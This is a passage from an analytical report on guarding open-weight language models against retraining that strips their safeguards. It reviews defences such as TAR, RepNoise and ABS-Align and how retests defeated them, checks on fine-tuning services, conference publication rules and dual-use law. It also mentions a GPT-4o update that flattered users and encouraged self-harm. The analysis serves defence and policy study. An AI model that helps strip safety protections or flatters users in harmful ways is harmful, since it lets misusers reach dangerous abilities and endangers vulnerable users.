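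The first results for the TAR defence looked very good. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights answered 70.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly without a defence, and 28.1% with TAR, which is close to chance. After up to 26 kinds of retraining, the average with TAR was 35.2%, while every other method in the comparison ended above 61%. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might train for about 500 steps.

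The protection lowered scores on tests of unrelated knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also worked much less well for refusals than for weapons knowledge. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary model. The defended model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Refusal is the safeguard that matters for most of the harms in the alignment datasets, so even on the original figures, TAR would have done little to stop someone from repurposing an alignment method for those harms.

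### What independent tests found

Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), using the published model and the original team's code. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random elements. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third only partly worked. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, not far below the undefended model. The best result matters because an attacker can try several times and keep the best model. The old figures were within the range of the new ones, so the original report was accurate but reflected runs in which the defence happened to do well.

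RepNoise, another defence from 2024, had the same weakness. It pushes a model's internal states for harmful text towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But in two of the settings that Qi and colleagues repeated, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

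The side effects were also worse than the first paper suggested. TAR's updated model scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% before the defence. It often produced gibberish in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The defence had apparently damaged the model's ordinary refusals too, since the share of harmful requests on other subjects that it complied with rose from 22% to 32% on one test.

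Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly what a safeguard resists, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A repurposed constrained method would aim for much the same result. After the worst attack, all 21 models, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

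TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the model's general-knowledge score had already dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack, partly because the model no longer gave answers in the requested format. Hossain and colleagues also applied each of seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After tuning, one called Booster reduced harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that accidentally damages a model's safety while adapting it to its business.

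*TamperBench* doesn't measure how well a defence would hold against a constrained alignment method, because none of its nine kinds of tampering was one. But ordinary retraining already gets past all the defences with little loss of ability, and a method designed to preserve usefulness would probably do at least as well. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described tamper resistance as a central unsolved problem and said that existing safeguards typically fail when someone alters the weights.

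### A defence for a narrower problem

The more recent *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) has a more modest goal, which is to defend against attacks that involve no retraining. A model's refusals can depend on a small number of its neurons, the units that make up the network, so someone who has the weights can disable safety by interfering with those neurons. The paper's method, ABS-Align, trains the model on safety preferences while gradually switching off the neurons that refusals depend on most, so that other parts of the network have to take over. It then switches the original neurons back on.

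The training takes only 1,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 1,000 other examples. On four models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights, it reduced harmfulness after one attack of this kind from 0.71–0.81 to 0.11–0.33. The models also became harder to jailbreak, although the training included no jailbreak prompts. Across ten types of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 42–69% to 13–33%.

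Needless refusals stayed rare, at no more than 4 of 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. That figure makes the result look better than it is, because the training data included XSTest's other 150 harmless prompts.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude harmful fine-tuning from the attacks ABS-Align is meant to stop. A repurposed alignment method is a form of fine-tuning, so their work is not evidence that ABS-Align would protect against it. ABS-Align does put the Peking team's public data to good use.

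### Removing an ability or hiding it

On present evidence, filtering dangerous facts out of a model's training data protects it better than suppressing them later. The fairest comparison comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which tested filtering and circuit breaking on the same kind of model with the same retraining. Rosati and colleagues' results make the size of the advantage uncertain, but no safeguard added after a model has learned such facts has survived independent tests nearly as well as filtering appeared to in *Deep Ignorance*.

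Methods meant to erase knowledge after pre-training may only hide it. Qi and colleagues found that the first published version of TAR scored near chance on the biology questions in the standard format but above 45% when they asked the same questions in a chat format, so much of the knowledge was still there. Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found a fault in their training data and released a corrected version. It no longer had this weakness, but it answered harmless biology questions with gibberish, so hiding the knowledge more thoroughly had also removed some useful related knowledge.

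A model's general willingness to cause harm may not depend on any separate ability that developers could remove. A model that can write a persuasive letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one if it agrees to. That leaves developers with suppressing the harmful behaviour, which is a weaker defence than removing an ability, or controlling access to the model.

### Controlling who can train the model

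If a model's weights are closed, only the developer can choose how to train it, and the developer can also correct mistakes after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way, because its weights are public. A developer that plans to release weights can first offer limited access and watch how people use the model, which Casper and colleagues call staged deployment.

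Fine-tuning services are the weak point. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a demonstration in which retraining through OpenAI's service weakened the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. Providers can respond with several controls:

| Control | What it can stop | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Training methods that the provider doesn't offer | People who want to study, adapt or privately run the model |
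| Screening of training data | Datasets with a lot of openly harmful material | Customers whose honest work involves such material |
| Tests of the retrained model | Losses of safety that show up in the tests, whatever caused them | The provider, and customers it wrongly suspects |
| Identity checks | Anonymous use, and repeat attempts by people already caught | Customers who can't or don't want to prove who they are |

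According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), current safeguards focus on screening. Before training, the provider runs classifiers on the customer's data and rejects any dataset with too much flagged content. This catches careless misuse, but *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) shows that any defence that judges examples one at a time has basic limits.

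Screening is also poorly suited to alignment data. A classifier that only counts harmful text would presumably flag safety preference pairs even when the customer wants a safer model. The same text can be used to make a model safer or less safe, so the provider learns more by testing the finished model.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that examines the training data, questions both the original and the fine-tuned model, and gives the job a risk score. In more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tuned models, the best version caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

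Catching over half the attacks is useful, particularly if the provider can ban the customer. But if attacks are rare, most flagged jobs would be harmless. Suppose one job in 1,000 is malicious. Out of 100,000 jobs, the agent would flag about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 harmless ones, so roughly one flagged job in 19 would be malicious. Unless a person reviewed the flagged jobs, the provider would turn away many honest customers. Egler and colleagues also found it hard to detect when harmless training had accidentally weakened a model's safety slightly.

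These checks would work about as well against a repurposed constrained method as against any other, since they depend on the data and the result rather than the algorithm. But they exist only where a provider does the training, which is a serious weakness.

### Restricting the data

Someone who has a model's open weights still needs data to train on. WMDP reports that its questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and the collection of papers that goes with its biology questions is available only to people who register. O'Brien and colleagues, who used that collection to build their filter, decided not to release the documents the filter removed, because they would have made a convenient collection of the material it was meant to keep out. Such restrictions take little away from the public and could slow down someone without expert help.

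Restricting access to alignment datasets would do much less to prevent most of the harms they cover, because PKU-SafeRLHF is already public and abusive or fraudulent text is easy to find or generate. Restrictions are most useful for new data that takes expertise to produce, provided the developer imposes them before anyone downloads a copy.

Restrictions also make it harder to check whether defences work. Qi and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of TAR and RepNoise because the teams behind both methods had published their models and code. Rosati and colleagues could question *Deep Ignorance* for the same reason. Without those releases, developers might still believe that TAR withstands hundreds of steps of retraining. Registration is a reasonable compromise if independent critics can gain access through it. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that auditors of open-weight models need full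 access to the weights and internal states.

### The patient adversary

All the protections built into a model's weights make the model harder to retrain, but none makes retraining impossible. Casper and colleagues say that with enough training on enough data, someone can undo any model's safeguards. So a developer has to decide how difficult retraining needs to be.

The retraining that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood ran for 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that this cost around $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more. They think good training data may be the main obstacle. This seems plausible, because the WMDP material cost about a thousand times as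 much as the run. But they say nobody knows how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

Costs should be higher for larger models because each step takes more computing power, but it is unknown whether they also need more steps. The forum post reports finding no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size, even though the most dangerous models are far larger than those in the experiments.

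Attackers also have the advantage of time, because a released model has to withstand methods that nobody had thought of when it came out. Rosati and colleagues published their results 14 months after the release of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

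## How should such methods be published and regulated?

No safeguard inside a model reliably stops a patient person from retraining it, so preventing misuse depends heavily on controls outside the model. Conferences, funders and governments can make rules about publishing a method, releasing or changing a model, or using one to do harm. So far, almost all rules on publishing alignment methods come from the conferences where researchers present them.

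### What conferences ask authors to say

ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires every paper to include a statement of its potential broader impact. For work whose consequences are already well known, the 2026 call for papers provides a statement that authors may copy word for word. It says that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, which comments on it but can't reject it. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject the paper.

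NeurIPS, a conference of similar standing, required a separate impact section in 2020 and replaced it a year later with a checklist. In the 2026 checklist, NeurIPS asks authors whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and gives malicious use as an example of a negative effect. Authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" have to explain why, but neither answer is generally grounds for rejection. NeurIPS also asks what safeguards accompany any data or models with a high risk of misuse.

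The conference's Code of Ethics is stricter. NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers to consider foreseeable misuse and reserves the right to reject a paper or revoke its publication. The code's reading list has one entry under "dual use problem", the 2022 paper on toxic molecules.

NeurIPS expects a paper whose main contribution is an algorithm to make clear how to reproduce it, but its question about safeguards covers only data and models. A team with a new alignment method can therefore limit access to a model it has trained, but it can hardly keep the method vague and still meet that standard.

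### Is constrained alignment a generic algorithm?

NeurIPS asks authors to point out any "direct path to any negative applications". But as ThinkSafe's checklist showed, it does not expect a warning about deepfakes in a paper on "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks".

Papers on constrained alignment need a misuse warning, though the case is close. A faster optimiser helps someone make deepfakes only if they separately decide to build a deepfake model. An alignment method is designed to change how harmful a model's answers are, so using it to make them more harmful is much closer to its normal function. The counterargument is that this is equally true of ordinary preference training, and a warning that belongs in hundreds of papers gives readers little information.

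The 2022 NeurIPS checklist addressed that counterargument by asking authors to point out a direct path to harm "even if it's not specific to your work", and by adding that foundational research can still affect society. The 2026 checklist has neither remark, which makes it easier for researchers who submit a general method to answer "not applicable".

Some methods are harder to classify. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the damage that safety training often does to a model's other abilities. Their method estimates which weight changes would affect general skills such as reasoning and coding, and removes those changes from each step of safety training. They describe it as "plug-and-play" and have published the code. They could reasonably call it an optimisation technique, which needs no warning under the NeurIPS guidance, or a safety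 method, which probably does, and the checklist doesn't settle which description counts.

Warnings about misuse would also be more useful if they were specific. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, expects authors to identify the people their work affects, weigh harms against benefits and explain why they went ahead. They must also list their mitigations or, if they have none, the remaining risks. A paper like SACPO could do this in a page by identifying who might plausibly misuse the method, comparing it with simpler ways to get an unsafe model, and stating which released materials are themselves harmful.

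### What authors write

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words and ranged from "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with rates of 25% in theory, 24% in optimisation and 2% in applications. Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms.

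NeurIPS had allowed very theoretical papers to opt out, so a quarter doing so isn't evidence of bad faith. But the figures show that people working on general techniques were the least likely to discuss consequences, and most of the mathematics behind constrained alignment consists of such techniques.

Few authors seem to have spent long on their broader impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. They treated the statement with "nonchalance" and saw it as a "burden", and the majority spent less than two hours on it.

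Checklists haven't obviously done better. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 3,214 checklists published by the organisers of EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference. In the main track, 53% of authors didn't report discussing any potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question and were supposed to explain why, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

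Word counts are a crude measure, since "we release no data" is a good explanation in four words. But a "yes" can also be uninformative. Jinnath and Zhao found authors who claimed to have discussed risks but pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. They recommend a minimum word count and closer scrutiny of the answers about risk. Closer scrutiny seems more promising, because a minimum word count would probably make weak explanations longer without improving them.

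*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reviewed a much smaller field and found that researchers seldom wrote ethics statements and often made poor use of the ones they did write. It blames the NeurIPS checklist in particular, for making ethics look like bureaucracy and for putting the answers where readers won't see them. It suggests that conferences show authors good examples and ask for the statement a week before the paper is due.

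### Does review change the research?

A thin statement might not matter if reviewers made authors change what they do. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested this using ICLR, the only one of the three big machine learning conferences that publishes all its submissions and reviews. They found 2,498 papers that a reviewer had flagged for ethical concerns. ICLR had rejected 1,857 of these or the authors had withdrawn them, and the team traced 446 to a later public version. They then compared the two versions on the point that had worried the reviewer:

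| Change in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the research itself stayed the same. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions once the paper was rejected. One researcher told the team that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

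The study can't show how many of the 76 changes the flags caused, because it didn't compare flagged papers with unflagged ones. It also misses authors who abandoned a project after a flag, which would be the strongest effect. Only three of the 25 invited researchers agreed to an interview. The flags cover privacy, discrimination and consent as well as misuse, so the result for dual-use concerns alone could differ.

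Even so, the main finding is believable, because researchers have already collected the data and run the experiments by the time a reviewer sees the paper. Nishi and colleagues propose an ethics review before that stage. They also want researchers who resubmit a flagged paper to another conference to disclose the flag in confidence, so that an independent ethics reviewer can look at the problem again. Disclosure would take little effort. Early review would be harder for work on training methods, because researchers often don't know which of their ideas will work until they have tried them.

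Authors don't always act on a risk they recognise. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025; current version covers papers up to 2026) audited 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. These agents are much closer to a usable weapon than an alignment method is. Although 57% of the papers acknowledged dual use, only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers had protected their own experiment, for instance by running the agent in an isolated environment. The code for 39% of the agents was publicly available, and only 7% of the papers reported withholding code or restricting access for security reasons.

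Most of those papers predate the stricter rules that security conferences introduced for 2026. All six conferences in the audit now reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, so repeating the audit in a year or two would show whether the threat of rejection works better than a checklist.

### The case for publishing and the case for restraint

The best argument for publishing alignment methods is that most of their users want safer models. Withholding SafeDPO would have deprived developers of a much faster method and done little to stop misusers, who could already do most of what it makes possible.

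Publication also lets other people find mistakes, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR and RepNoise. A company's secret alignment method could fail in the same way without outsiders knowing.

Secrecy wouldn't last long either. In 2024, Liu and colleagues, Wachi and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues each published a method for constrained alignment that relied on the same formula for the best model. If any one team had held back, the idea would still have come out that year. Secrecy works only if every team that has an idea withholds it, so the least cautious team effectively decides for the rest.

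The case for restraint is that publication can't be undone, while an author who waits can still publish later. Even if experts could easily rediscover a method, others might not be able to. A fraudster who could never derive a training algorithm may be able to run one that comes with tested settings and instructions. The benefits of openness also depend on someone using the published work for defence, which authors tend to assume will happen.

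The case for publishing today's constrained methods is stronger than the case for withholding them. The formula is already public and simpler alternatives work well, so keeping a new variant secret would remove very little risk. The case for publishing the materials that go with a method is weaker. A misuser can immediately use a collection of harmful answers or a model with its safeguards removed, and critics can usually check the research through controlled access.

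A team would have good reason to warn the affected companies before publishing a training technique that reliably evaded the checks in commercial fine-tuning services, or one that preserved a model's ability to do long tasks where simple methods destroy it.

### Who gains from disclosure in different fields

In their 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publication helps attackers if they couldn't easily have found the knowledge themselves and are able to use it. It helps defenders if they can turn the knowledge into a fix and get that fix to the people who need it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against simply copying the habits of computer security, where openness has a good record, because many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions that no one can patch like software.

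Disclosure works well for software flaws because the company that makes a program is responsible for fixing it and can send the fix to millions of machines. Whoever finds a flaw tells the company, the company writes a patch, and the finder then publishes the details. Many people install patches late, and attackers read the announcements too, but disclosure generally leaves software safer than secrecy would.

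In biology, a fix may take years. Publishing a way to make a virus spread more easily doesn't give anyone a vaccine. But some biological weaknesses can be patched like software flaws. The Microsoft team that found gaps in DNA suppliers' screening software could warn the software's developers before publishing, because there were only a few developers and they could issue an update.

A provider can respond to a newly discovered jailbreak by changing a closed model or its filters, so it makes sense for researchers to tell the provider privately. They don't always do so. Happe and Cito found that 17% of the papers they reviewed reported deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of those mentioned telling the provider.

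Notifying the developer achieves much less for an open-weight model. The developer can protect its next release but can't repair the copies people already have. Notification is even less suited to a dual-use alignment method, which isn't a flaw in anybody's product. Wachi and colleagues' safety function might measure something other than safety, but they could not have reported this to a vendor because there was nothing to patch. Defenders can still use what they learn from such a paper in future models and in the tests that fine-tuning services run.

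### How the life sciences review dual-use research

Biologists have had a formal system for dealing with dual-use research for much longer. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council listed kinds of experiments that deserved review because they could be misused. The issue became urgent when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The teams published their work in 2012, after a few months of restrictions. A freeze on US federal funding for such work lasted until 2017.

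The most developed American version of the system was a policy from May 2024. It covered research with listed pathogens and toxins that could produce certain dangerous results, as well as research expected to make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. In outline, review worked like this:

1. The lead scientist checked whether a project involved a covered agent and could be expected to produce one of the dangerous results.
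2. A review committee at the scientist's institution checked that judgment.
3. If the project was covered, the committee weighed its risks and benefits and helped write a plan to reduce the risks. The plan could change the experiment, the laboratory precautions or the way the team would communicate its results.
4. The federal agency paying for the work decided whether to accept the plan. Research on enhanced pandemic pathogens also needed review at the level of the government department.
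5. The institution kept checking the project, since an experiment can produce a danger that nobody predicted.

This has two advantages over a conference checklist. It starts before the experiment, and someone other than the author can stop the funding. But it relies on the scientist to notice the problem first, and it requires a lot of administration.

### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, sent researchers two notices about the order. The second, in June 2025, dealt with terminating or suspending dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). In September, Reason (2025), a libertarian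 magazine, reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

The United States Government approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for some research abroad. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the ban covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily, weakening vaccines against it or recreating an extinct one. Other life sciences research faces stricter review and reporting, including independent assessments of some projects, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

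*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift from regulating a limited list of pathogens to judging research by its potential consequences. A list is easy to apply but misses anything that isn't on it. Judging consequences covers more, but scientists and officials have to predict the results and may disagree. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the restrictions will also stop carefully supervised work that helps countries prepare for outbreaks.

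The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research barely covers AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, including research done entirely on computers. The policy doesn't forbid using AI in hazardous biological projects. It is relevant to an alignment method only if someone applies the method to biology, and even then the government would only monitor the work.

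### Would the same system work for language models?

Some ethicists have proposed treating research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern. They would adapt biology's categories of dangerous experiments to AI, test how models could be deliberately abused, have independent testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and publish the results with the model. They would also divide responsibility among researchers, companies and users, so that scientists aren't answerable for everything others later do with a system. They don't want to ban the research, and they accept that self-regulation might be enough.

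Oversight modeled on the system for biological research would face several obstacles. That system works mainly through government grants, but private companies pay for most large language models. Rules in one country also don't bind researchers in another. Earlier biosafety guidance, written in terms better suited to lawyers, asked scientists to judge whether remote scenarios were plausible, and it had little lasting effect on laboratory work. Reviewers also have to weigh benefits, which is difficult for a model not built for a particular purpose.

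The risks of training methods are also harder to specify than those of biology experiments, where the researcher can usually name the agent and the property that might change. A committee reviewing SACPO before publication would have had a formula, some public data and a 7-billion-parameter model that was already easy to misuse. It might have asked for a clearer warning and a check on the released materials. It would have had little reason to stop the paper, and the same review would have delayed hundreds of similar papers.

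The review would be more worthwhile for projects that create something dangerous during research, such as an expert-written dataset about weapons or a deliberately unsafe version of a very capable model. These are much more like a modified virus than an equation is, because a copy can leak and someone can use it immediately. A company could run such a review internally without waiting for a law, provided that the reviewers had the power to block a project.

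### When retraining a model brings legal duties

In its 2025 guidance, the machine learning conference ICML listed the European Union's AI Act among the rules that papers might have to follow. But the Act largely does not apply to research. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and its duties begin when someone supplies a model or system, not when someone publishes an algorithm.

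The Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Providers of most open-weight models released under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including testing the model, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

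Someone who retrains another company's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this: the retraining must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification. If the person can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

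The Commission also uses $10^{23}$ operations as its guide to whether a model is general-purpose in the first place. The threshold for a modifier is therefore never likely to be below about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. Alignment runs of the size described in the research papers come nowhere near this, even on the generous assumption that every chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second without pause, roughly the peak speed of an H200:

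| Training run | Computing power, at most |
|---|---|
| BSO, larger model: 45 minutes on one chip | $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations |
| SafeDPO: 23 minutes on 16 chips | $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations |
| $1,200 of rented chips at $2 an hour | $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations |
| *Lowest likely threshold for a modifier* | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations |

The BSO run would have to be about 12,000 times larger to reach the threshold. The $1,200 in the table is the reported cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3. That model took far more than $10^{23}$ operations to train, so its threshold would be much higher than the one shown.

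A threshold based on computing power makes sense for finding people who have added substantial abilities to a model, but it is nearly useless for finding people who have removed its safeguards, because that takes very little computing. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because it would burden thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, while criminals would not register. The Act also applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a modified model for free may fall outside it.

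The Act can address the danger indirectly by regulating the original developer. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks from the model's release and use. For an open-weight model, those risks plainly include other people tampering with its safeguards.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar gap. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other major modifications. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The wording is somewhat unclear about whether an outsider who retrains such a model must also count the original developer's operations. Either way, a small group with a rented machine would fall below the revenue threshold, and most open-weight models it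 could run are well below the computing threshold. The law also doesn't forbid releasing weights.

### Laws against harmful acts

Under criminal law, it usually doesn't matter how the offender made the tool. Someone who uses a retrained model to write letters from a fake bank commits fraud, just as someone who writes them by hand does. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Prosecutors don't have to find out whether the offender used SACPO, a simpler method or a model that somebody else had modified.

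These laws avoid most of the difficulties of regulating methods. They don't burden honest researchers, don't require a definition of a dangerous algorithm, and still apply when the technology changes. People who knowingly supply a tool for a crime may also be liable, which could matter for the applications that 10a Labs classed as explicitly malicious. But it is hard to prove what a supplier knew when the model also has legitimate uses.

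Laws against misuse mostly operate after the harm is done. That may be acceptable for many frauds, where the police can sometimes trace the money and a court can order compensation. It is inadequate for weapons that could kill many people, so the case for controls on models and data is strongest for those weapons. Criminal law also can't protect people from a government that censors them, because that government writes the law.
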